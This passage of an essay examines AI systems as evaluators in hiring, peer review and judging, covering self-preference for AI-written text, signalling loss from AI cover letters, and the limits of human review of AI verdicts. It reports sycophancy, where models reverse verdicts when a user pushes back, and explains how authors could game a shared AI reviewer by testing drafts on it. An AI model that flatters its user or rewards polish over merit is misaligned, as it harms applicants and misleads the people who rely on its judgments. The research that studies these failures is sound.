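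The CV study describes its main result as self-preference, but a model that favours AI writing in general would also choose its own summary over a person's. When the models compared their summaries with one another's, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries to GPT-4o's, DeepSeek by 28 points and GPT-4o by 39. Comparisons with LLaMA look more like self-preference, since DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 69 points while LLaMA favoured DeepSeek's by only 7. After the adjustment for writing features, the largest gap in favour of a model's own text was about 16 points. When the researchers used people's judgments of quality as the standard instead, no gap was statistically significant.

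Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a similar preference outside hiring. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to cite in a literature review or which film to buy, reading each pair of descriptions in both orders. Thirteen research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with GPT-4's description.

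| Item | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Research papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films, so part of the models' preference may be a reasonable response to better writing. The product results are the strongest evidence of bias, because people preferred the human descriptions. When GPT-3.5 wrote the film descriptions, the gap between people's and models' preference for them disappeared (57% and 56%). Only six people judged each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues describe their human comparison as preliminary.

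They suspect a halo effect, in which a model rates something more highly because an AI wrote its description. In an earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), they also considered a less worrying explanation. An abstract's style is a sample of the paper's style, so a reader may reasonably draw conclusions from it. The same is true of a CV when the job involves writing, but much less so of an advertisement, which the product's maker may not have written.

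Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the 2025 data to separate a taste for AI text from self-preference. All five models had both written and chosen, so he could fit the equation

share choosing the AI text = average + effect of the writer + effect of the chooser + γ + error

where γ applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model. The effect of the writer captures how much all five models like one model's prose, and γ captures any extra liking for their own. Across the three types of item, γ came to 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. By contrast, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his calculation uses public data.

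If the result carries over to hiring, applicants don't need to know which model an employer uses, because any model that writes well will help them. Employers also could not solve the problem by choosing a model that few applicants use. However, all five models are from 2024 or earlier, and Popov found that two of three much newer models did favour texts from their own family.

### When every applicant can write a good letter

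An advantage that depends on other people writing their own applications will shrink as more of them use AI. What happens to the employer is less obvious. Economists explain the value of a good cover letter with the theory of signalling, which Michael Spence proposed in 1973. A tailored letter takes effort, and the effort costs a capable worker less. The letter reveals ability as long as

cost to a capable worker < expected gain from a tailored letter < cost to a less capable worker

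because then only capable workers find it worth writing. Suppose a tailored letter increases a worker's expected earnings by $5, and writing it costs a capable worker $3 of effort and a less capable one $8. Only the capable worker writes one. If a language model reduces both costs to a few cents, both workers send a tailored letter and the employer can't tell them apart.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. They analysed about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. Each application had a short letter and a bid, the worker's price for the job. A language model scored the letters on nine criteria. Five were about how well the letter fitted the job and counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English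 and a professional tone. A letter got no credit for fit if the worker had pasted nearly the same text into another application.

Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. In the final months of the data, from late March 2024, a one-standard-deviation improvement was worth $14.85, a fall of 42%. That understates the change, because the scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation was a bigger improvement than before. Dividing the effect of the letter by the effect of the bid values each point on the 18-point scale at about $9.20 before ChatGPT and about $3.30 afterwards, a fall of 64%.

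The letters also became less informative about the workers. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters. This held even when Galdin and Silbert compared applications by the same person. Workers with better letters were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Among letters from the website's own AI writing tool, those from applications that took longer tended to score lower. In the later period, good letters no longer predicted who would complete the job.

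Other things changed over the same years, including the average number of applicants per job, which rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the earlier market to estimate the effect of losing the letters alone. In their simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. One reason is that able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers had little except price to go on. Wages fell by 5%, but employers' overall gains hardly changed because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The simulation assumes that letters are worthless, but employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the actual effect was probably smaller.

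The human employers on Freelancer.com gave good letters less weight as AI writing spread. An AI evaluator might not adjust in the same way. The researchers asked a model to score how well each letter fitted the job, and its average score rose from 5.2 points before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the later period, although the letters had become less informative. An employer who used such scores to rank applicants would be rewarding a quality that no longer had much to do with ability.

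### The case for writing help

When everyone wrote their own applications, a programmer who wrote excellent code but awkward English may have lost jobs to a worse programmer with better English. A language model removes the awkwardness without changing the programmer's skill, so polish makes the evaluation more accurate here. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* cites an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which automatic writing help for job seekers' CVs improved the writing and increased hiring.

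The argument is probably strongest when a model does the screening. Because models favour AI-written text so heavily, applicants who write in imperfect English without help could be at a greater disadvantage than with a human reader. Laurito and colleagues suggest that AI prose may also do well because it lacks signs of the writer's class or nationality. If so, applicants who rewrite their CVs with a language model are partly protecting themselves from discrimination by class or nationality, which predates AI screening.

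The Freelancer.com evidence gives the argument less support. Before ChatGPT, the combined score for skills, experience, clear English and tone had no significant effect on whom employers hired, after allowing for how well the letter fitted the job. Employers may not have cared about imperfect English in a programmer, or they may have been used to it, because most applicants came from countries where English is not the main language. But the score mixed clear English with three other qualities, and neither this study nor the CV experiments compared native with non-native speakers. The size of the disadvantage that AI removes is therefore unknown.

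Laurito and colleagues call the cost of a good language model a "gate tax" on people who need one to get fair treatment from an AI evaluator. People who can't pay it fall behind, and the rest pay to avoid a penalty they should never have faced. Cheap or free models reduce this tax, but they also hasten the point at which everyone's letter looks the same. Non-native speakers would then no longer be penalized for their English, but able applicants among them could no longer use the letter to show that they understood the job.

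Whether help with English conceals something relevant depends on the job. Prose style is mostly presentation for a programmer, but it is part of the work for someone who will answer customers' emails. An employer hiring for the email job could ask for a supervised writing sample and let applicants use any tools they like for the rest of the application.

### An opponent in court, none in hiring

In court, the other side can answer a polished argument. If an advocate makes a weak precedent sound decisive, her opponent has every reason to point out that it concerned a different law. But rival job applicants never see each other's CVs, so they can't object when one of them describes two weeks of filing as "managing records".

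Tests by Suttle and Lillis give an idea of how much an opponent matters. DeepSeek-chat changed 76% of its verdicts after reading only the case against them. When both sides argued, the stronger advocate won about 69% of the trials on average, compared with 50% for an even split. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show exactly how much difference an opponent makes. But a judge that accepts almost any one-sided argument can't rule for both sides when they oppose each other. An opponent was less important for the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which changed at most 19% of their verdicts after reading only the case against them.

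Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time, instead of 11%, when the one-sided argument came as a reply to that verdict in the same conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. With two opposing parties, there is no single user to agree with. An employer who let rejected applicants argue with the AI evaluator in a chat would recreate the one-sided version.

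An opponent's reply can correct the imbalance only if the opponent argues about as well as the other side. GPT-4o lost up to 91% of its cases against a much stronger advocate, even though it replied every time. People who represent themselves, or who can afford only a weaker model, could be at a similar disadvantage.

If both sides in court have equally good help, neither gains an advantage, and the judge sees the best case for each. Equal help for job applicants also removes the unfair advantage, but it leaves the employer with less information. On Freelancer.com, ratings and other visible details about workers explained only about 3% of the differences in their ability, so an employer there who can no longer learn much from cover letters would need other evidence, such as a short paid trial.

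## Are human evaluators harder to sway?

Good delivery and a famous name sway people too, so the faults of AI evaluators count against using them only if the people they would replace do better. People seem to do better on short texts. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mildly disliked most of the features that reward models favoured, and in the one by Laurito and colleagues, people chose AI-written product descriptions far less often than models did. But university markers rewarded long essays at least as much as the AI did.

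Neither Li, Wang and colleagues nor Baumann and colleagues gave their rewritten papers to human reviewers, so there is no direct comparison of human and AI evaluators for research papers. Most of the evidence on people comes from experiments that changed the delivery of a lecture or the name on a paper.

### A charming lecturer and a famous author

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor to lecture on the application of mathematical game theory to the training of doctors, a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an authority in the field, and coached him to be warm and funny while giving a talk full of contradictions and invented words. The 55 psychiatrists, social workers, educators and others who saw the lecture, live or on video, mostly rated it favourably. Naftulin and colleagues concluded that a good performance can give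 an audience the illusion of having learned something.

The experiment had no comparison lecture with real content, and the questionnaire did not ask people how much they had learned. Later researchers addressed the first problem by varying content and delivery separately and then testing the listeners. In a 1982 review of these experiments, Philip Abrami, Les Leventhal and Raymond Perry found that expressive delivery raised ratings substantially but test results only a little, while richer content mainly raised test results and had little effect on ratings. Presentation can therefore sway human evaluators considerably too.

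Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad addressed the second gap in 2014 by showing students the original recording and asking them directly about their learning. The students again rated the lecture well, but they did not believe they had learned much from it. The AI reviewers of the rewritten research papers did not separate style from merit as well. Still, noticing that an entertaining talk was empty is easier than deciding whether a confidently written paper is right.

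The author's name has a larger effect. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and Novice*, asked researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. The paper was otherwise identical, so switching between the two names changed the rejection rate by 42 percentage points. Playing a paper's evidence up instead of down raised the share of favourable AI ratings by 13 points, although the two experiments measured different outcomes.

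Models have this weakness too. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, assess ten papers from a leading journal more than 400,000 times, using invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or a less famous public university nearby. Papers attributed to the less famous universities got lower quality scores in every field, but the effect on recommendations to reject was small and mostly disappeared under stricter statistical tests. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether models or humans are swayed more.

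Hiding the names is a partial remedy for both. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal in which authors from top institutions had fewer papers accepted when reviewers could not see who they were. Reviewers often recognise senior authors anyway, and GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten papers until the researchers altered the titles and abstracts. A journal can try to hide an author's name, but reviewers still have to read the prose.

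### When two committees judge the same papers

Human reviewers also disagree a great deal. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 10% of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. The organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review process again.

These two figures are compatible because most submissions fail. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers and they disagree on a share d, then half of the disagreements are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected:

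share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject = (d / 2) / a

With d = 0.23 and a around a quarter, this is about 46%. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of them. The real committees disagreed on 23%, which is better than a lottery but closer to it than to perfect agreement.

It is tempting to conclude that a consistent AI reviewer must be an improvement, but the experiment measured only random error, which authors can't exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human reviewer's scores have a typical random error of 0.8 points and a typical presentation effect of 0.1, while an AI reviewer's figures are 0.2 and 0.3. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

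typical total error = √(random error² + presentation effect²)

which gives 0.81 for the person and 0.36 for the AI. The AI is much more accurate on papers by authors who write as they always have, yet it offers three times as much to an author who sets out to please it. If 16 people read each paper, their random error falls to 0.2 and their total error to 0.22, assuming they all have the same small weakness for polish. No conference can afford 16 reviewers per paper, but three or four already help. Averaging 16 readings by the AI would only bring its 0.36 down to 0.30.

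### Wrong answers in good English

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare the same machine-written answers, produced with deliberate flaws such as factual errors, bad grammar or too little text. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical.

As a remedy, Wu and Aji adapted the Elo system from chess, in which a player's rating rises with each win, and rises more after a win against a strong opponent. They gave each answer source a separate rating for each criterion instead of the usual single rating, so that a win on language could no longer hide a loss on accuracy. The models' evaluations improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy, but the crowd workers' did not. Perhaps a separate question about accuracy didn't help the crowd workers because they didn't know which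 facts were wrong.

The models in this experiment are several generations old, and current ones have far more factual knowledge, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would miss such an error now. Scoring the criteria one at a time is also a less certain remedy than it looked, since it did little to separate them in later tests by Feuer and colleagues. The finding about people is probably less outdated, because crowd workers have changed less than the models.

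### Paid experts against Claude

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from the October 2026 experiment by King and Worthington. They used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to advise academics before they submit to a journal. The experts' 134 reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality. Most journals rely on unpaid reviewers with less time, so this was a harder test for the AI than a comparison with typical journal reviews would be.

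Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, once with the experts' instructions and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, which is from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It read every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the version with the experts' instructions won every comparison. *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the version with web search won 132 of 134, and that GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order in the other two.

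The table's ratings are for the version with web access, and its error rates are for the version without it. The ratings and the share of reviews with an error come from a detailed Chinese summary of the experiment on the news site Sina, *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

| Measure | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating out of 10 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Rating for advice on sources | 4.73 | 9.55 |
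| Rating for advice on figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 |
| Checks that found a claim about the paper to be wrong | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The AI's lead was largest on the most tedious parts of the job. Many of the experts did not mention the figures, and few people would run a dozen literature searches for someone else's draft.

Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each without knowing which review was which, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Sina emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). Because GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, the 87% mostly repeats the 26-out-of-30 result. A bigger weakness is that the editors had not read the papers. They could tell which review looked more useful, but a persuasive review with mistaken criticisms could have fooled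 them. GPT-5.5 had not seen the papers in the main comparison either. Dolan (2026) describes a later check in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, in which GPT-5.5 had the papers and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

The error rates address this problem more directly. A model split the reviews into separate claims and compared each with the paper, counting a claim as wrong only if the paper contradicted it. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper had no robustness checks when its fifth section described them. The model found errors in 152 of 956 claims from the human reviews and 57 of 1,039 from the AI reviews. When people rechecked 90 of the claims, they agreed with the model on 87, and in the other three the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The model also caught all 258 false statements the researchers had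 planted. So the difference in false claims is probably real. However, the audit did not count flaws that reviewers missed, and a true criticism can still be trivial.

### Did the AI reviews win on style?

To test whether the AI reviews won because GPT-5.5 favored their style, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI's style without changing their points. The human reviews' average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87, and none beat the AI review. Claude's reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were of similar length.

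This is a content-preserving rewrite like those in the experiments on research papers, but here it had essentially no effect. GPT-5.5's scores for research papers changed by 0.28 points when a rewriter played the evidence up instead of down, but fancier vocabulary and syntax hardly affected them. Its scores seem to depend little on an AI-like tone and more on how strongly a text states its own case. The two results can both be right because a reviewer's report on someone else's work has no such case to overstate.

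The sociologist Hendrik Erz accepts that language models review papers well, but he raises several objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026). He cites other researchers who found hardly any qualitative work among the papers, though King and Worthington say the collection ranges from statistics to purely qualitative studies. A language model also devised the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. These objections limit how far the result extends, but it's hard to see how they could explain why the human reviews lost every decided comparison. King and Worthington also have no obvious motive to favour AI. They run rapidPeer, and King set out to prove the value of human reviews, according to *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (Jones, 2026).

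More seriously, the experiment varied the reviewer but never the paper. It shows that Claude wrote better reviews of ordinary drafts, whose authors wanted to find problems before a journal did. They had no reason to hide weaknesses, and none had written with Claude in mind. Authors who want a favourable verdict behave differently. The reviewers also did not have to decide which papers to accept, and King and Worthington did not measure whether the revisions improved the papers. An evaluator can be excellent at finding things to improve and still give two versions of the same paper different scores.

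### Comparisons that point both ways

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite two from 2026 with opposite results. For 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors read human reviews of 40 manuscripts alongside reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, without being told which were which, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. These results may not conflict, because the first study compared the content of the reviews and the second compared editors' ratings, and the models and journals also differed.

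*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is the most thorough test with human judges. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. They asked whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Two other models did about as well as the best human reviewers.

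But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, the opposite of what King and Worthington found. This may be partly because King and Worthington used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Their audit also used a narrower definition of error. Checking a criticism against the manuscript would not reveal errors that a specialist would notice, because a criticism can be consistent with everything in the paper and still be wrong about the science.

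AAAI-26 added AI reviews to the human ones, and its organisers surveyed authors and reviewers about them. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report 5,834 responses on a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for spotting technical errors (+0.67) and raising new points (+0.61). They also thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues more (a disadvantage of 0.38) and contained more technical errors of their own (0.22). About 49% of the reviewers and committee members agreed that the AI had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed.

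Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from the AI. Unlike the human reviews, the AI reviews had no scores or recommendations. An author rating a human review was often rating someone who had just recommended rejecting the paper, which may be one reason authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did. The AI reviews might have been less popular if they had included a verdict.

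In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four current models for verdicts on 200 articles that had recently appeared in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*, and the models performed poorly. Depending on the model, the reviews recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% to 100% of the articles. After Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

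No human reviewers took part, and they might not have done much better. In a 2008 experiment by Sara Schroter and colleagues, reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* found on average fewer than three of the nine major errors that the researchers had put into a paper. Reviewers at top journals often ask for major revisions before accepting a paper, so harshness alone is weak evidence of bad judgment. The disagreement between models is harder to excuse. If a model demands major changes to every paper, an editor can't use its reviews to decide which ones deserve to be published.

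### Do human scores predict acceptance better?

Baumann and colleagues found apparent evidence that people are better at giving verdicts. Some reviewers at ICLR 2026 submitted reviews written by a language model, and detection software flagged about 21% of all reviews as AI-generated. For the 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review, they compared how well the average score of each kind predicted the conference's decision. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC was 0.822 for human scores and 0.710 for AI scores, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

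The comparison is circular, because the people who made the decisions had the human scores in front of them. They had the AI-generated scores too, but probably fewer per paper. ICLR papers received about four reviews on average, and most of those were human. An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a paper has three human scores and one AI score, that all four are rolls of a die, and that the conference accepts the papers with the highest averages. The correlations with that overall average would then be

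human average: √(3/4) ≈ 0.87

AI score: √(1/4) = 0.50

The human scores would predict the decisions much better even if no reviewer knew anything about the papers. The committee may also have given less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, which would widen the gap. So the difference between 0.822 and 0.710 is compatible with better human judgment but isn't evidence of it.

A fairer test would use a result that neither group of reviewers had influenced, such as the verdict of a fresh expert panel or whether other researchers could later reproduce the findings. Baumann and colleagues came closer to this when they had AI systems review 60 papers after the fact, since those reviews played no part in any decision. The AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores and at 0.49 with one another. GPT-5.5 agreed much better with human ratings in the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues,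 but their papers covered the whole range of quality, which makes agreement easier. If two human committees can disagree on nearly a quarter of submissions, a low correlation with human scores also partly reflects noise in those scores.

### One evaluator in many places

Suppose that AI and human evaluators were equally accurate and, on average, equally easy to sway. There would still be a difference between them, because thousands of institutions can use the same model. Imagine a qualified applicant whose plain writing gives each evaluator a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If she applies to k employers, then

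chance that all of them wrongly reject her = 0.2ᵏ if their errors are independent, or 0.2 if they all make the same error

If five employers each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants and their errors are independent, a qualified applicant has about one chance in 3,000 of being rejected by all five. If all five use a model that makes the same mistake about her each time, she has one chance in five. The average number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people. Economists and computer scientists call this reliance on a shared model "algorithmic monoculture".

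Reality lies between these two cases. Human errors aren't independent either, since reviewers share biases, such as being less impressed by an unknown university. Employers use different AI models and prompts, and the models in Hamroun's experiment disagreed sharply about how strict to be. Even so, different models tend to make similar mistakes about which works are better, as the marks for university essays showed.

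AI reviewers also make similar comments. Baumann and colleagues converted reviews into lists of numbers and compared them the same way they had compared the papers. Two human reviews of the same ICLR paper had an average similarity of 0.81, and two AI reviews had 0.88. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no stock phrase appeared in human reviews of more than 1%. A second review is less useful if it repeats the first. The results for the *Nature* papers are less worrying, however. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, slightly more than the 25.8% that another human raised, and about a quarter of the AI's points were ones no human had made.

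An author can also test drafts privately on a widely used model, which can be very useful. Turner recommends it and mentions the psychologist Paul Bloom, who gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it first. Running those studies would improve both the paper and its score.

The same procedure works for presentation alone. Suppose an author writes ten versions of a paper with identical content, and that the lasting effect of presentation on the official score varies between versions with a standard deviation of σₚ. The author scores each version in private, with a random error of σₑ, and submits the best one. If both are normally distributed and the private model is the same as the official one, then

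expected gain ≈ 1.54 × σₚ² / √(σₚ² + σₑ²)

where 1.54 is how far the best of ten random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. With σₚ = 0.2 and σₑ = 0.5, the gain is 0.11 points. If the author has the model read each version ten times and uses the averages, σₑ falls to 0.16 and the gain rises to 0.24, not far from the 0.29 that rewriters achieved by playing up the evidence. The extra readings cost very little.

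Authors also adapt to whatever evaluators reward, and did so before AI. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) raises the concern that universal checks lead researchers to neglect unrewarded work, such as better theory, and concentrate on looking rigorous. Human reviewers have well-known tastes too, which academics learn over their careers. But an author who wants to test ten versions on people has to find ten willing colleagues, none of whom is likely to be the official reviewer. If the colleagues' tastes are unrelated to that reviewer's, the expected gain from choosing their favourite version is zero.

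## Does human review correct the AI's verdict?

Human review, in which a person checks an AI evaluator's verdict and can overturn it, is the most common safeguard against mistakes. A survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review in 2024. People and models have partly different weaknesses, so in principle each could catch the other's mistakes. In experiments, though, people who see a model's verdict tend to move towards it and often catch only a minority of its errors.

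### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces the idea to research on aviation, medicine and the military, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed in 2010. Their explanation was that people with several things to watch give less attention to whatever the machine seems to have covered. Language models may make the problem worse because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

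Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number a person sees, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A lecturer who would have given an essay 58 might see an AI mark of 66 and settle on 64. Because she changed the mark, she appears in the records as an active reviewer, but most of the AI's error remains.

To overturn a wrong verdict, a reviewer has to notice it is wrong and be willing to say so. Noticing takes time, knowledge of the subject and access to the work itself. Someone who reads only the AI's summary of an essay can't tell whether the summary left out the essay's worst mistake. Willingness depends more on the institution. If a marker can confirm an AI mark with one click but has to write a page to change it, she will probably confirm some marks she doubts.

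People also seem to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) varied this effort and benefit in maze puzzles that people solved with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in some conditions, although earlier studies had found no such effect. The paper concludes that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, so overreliance is not simply a fixed flaw in human thinking.

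### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose an AI evaluator gets 20 of 100 cases wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which corrects 6, but also overturns 5% of the 80 correct verdicts, which adds 4. That leaves 18 errors, so 100 human checks have removed only two. In general,

errors after review = wrong verdicts × (1 − share caught) + correct verdicts × share wrongly overturned

| AI errors per 100 cases | Share caught | Share wrongly overturned | Errors after review |
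|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 5% | 18 |
| 20 | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| 20 | 30% | 10% | 22 |
| 10 | 30% | 5% | 11.5 |
| 5 | 30% | 5% | 8.25 |
| 5 | 60% | 1% | 2.95 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if

AI error rate > share wrongly overturned / (share caught + share wrongly overturned)

For the reviewer in the first row, the threshold is 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14%. Her review slightly improves accuracy if the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, but lowers it considerably if the AI is wrong in only 5%. A real reviewer might overturn fewer verdicts after learning that the AI is usually right, but she would probably also catch fewer errors.

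Expecting people without special expertise to catch 30% of an AI's errors is realistic. In a pilot study for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed incorrect AI recommendations 62% of the time when the AI gave no explanation and 71% when it gave a predicted outcome as its explanation.

It also matters which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose polished writing caused 10 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 10% of those and 50% of the rest. She still catches 30% overall, but 9 of the 10 errors caused by polish remain. This could easily happen, because the reviewer reads the same polished text as the AI and never sees the plain version that would have scored lower.

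Reviewers also find it harder to stay vigilant as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that reliable systems make their overseers harder and more expensive to motivate. If one verdict in 100 is wrong and a proper check takes 20 minutes, even a perfect reviewer works for about 33 hours, on average, to find one error. Harvard Business School reports on a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters relied too much on a high-performing AI.

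### Following a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct an AI that favours one racial group. Their 528 participants read a job description and five CVs, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

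For high-status jobs, participants chose more white than non-white candidates 49% of the time when they had no recommendations. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. In the moderate-bias condition, the recommendations matched the average preferences of three real language models, which favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices considerably when the bias was severe.

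The participants were members of the public recruited online, not professional recruiters. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because people had chosen the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some were not reading carefully. More importantly, the other four candidates were equally good, so following the AI was not a mistake in any single trial, and a sensible person might use its recommendation to break a tie. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would accept a clearly worse candidate.

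It does show why checking cases one at a time is a poor defence against bias. Each participant saw only two sets of biased recommendations, and each set looked reasonable on its own. The pattern would appear only across many decisions, as would a preference for polished CVs. A recruiter reading one well-written CV can't tell how much of its AI score came from the writing.

Kaya and Bogers (2026) are more optimistic in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. They compared gender bias on a recruitment platform when recruiters searched for candidates themselves, when an AI matched candidates to jobs, and when the two worked together. They conclude that human oversight is important for reducing bias. The recruiters were working on real vacancies, an advantage over a four-minute exercise. However, the comparison was not randomised, so the jobs and candidates may also have differed between the three settings.

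### When the AI explains its verdict

An explanation should help a reviewer find mistakes, but it can also persuade her to accept them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this on real entries to a health innovation competition. According to Harvard Business School, 72 experts and 156 other screeners took part. They assessed 48 proposals without AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

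Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it advised rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI. But the written rationales increased agreement without further improving decisions, and more persuasive rationales had more influence. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the rationales led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

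Presentation can therefore affect a decision twice. An applicant's polished proposal may raise the AI's score, and the AI's polished rationale may then persuade the person checking that score. Lane and colleagues did not vary the proposals' wording, so the size of the combined effect is unknown. An experiment could measure it by giving reviewers plain and polished versions of the same proposals, each with the AI's verdict on that version.

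One remedy is to make people think before they accept advice. In an experiment with 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with three designs that made participants think more carefully about the advice. These designs reduced overreliance significantly more than the explanations did.

### Doctors checking a model's answers

Medicine provides better evidence on expert reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. They answered each question alone, read the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

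That is good evidence that AI helps physicians, but the physicians did not improve on the AI, which is what human review is supposed to do. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34%), but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right (10%). They therefore made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 if they had accepted every answer from CORA.

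Sources also affected whether physicians who started with the right answer kept it when CORA disagreed, which happened in 48 cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

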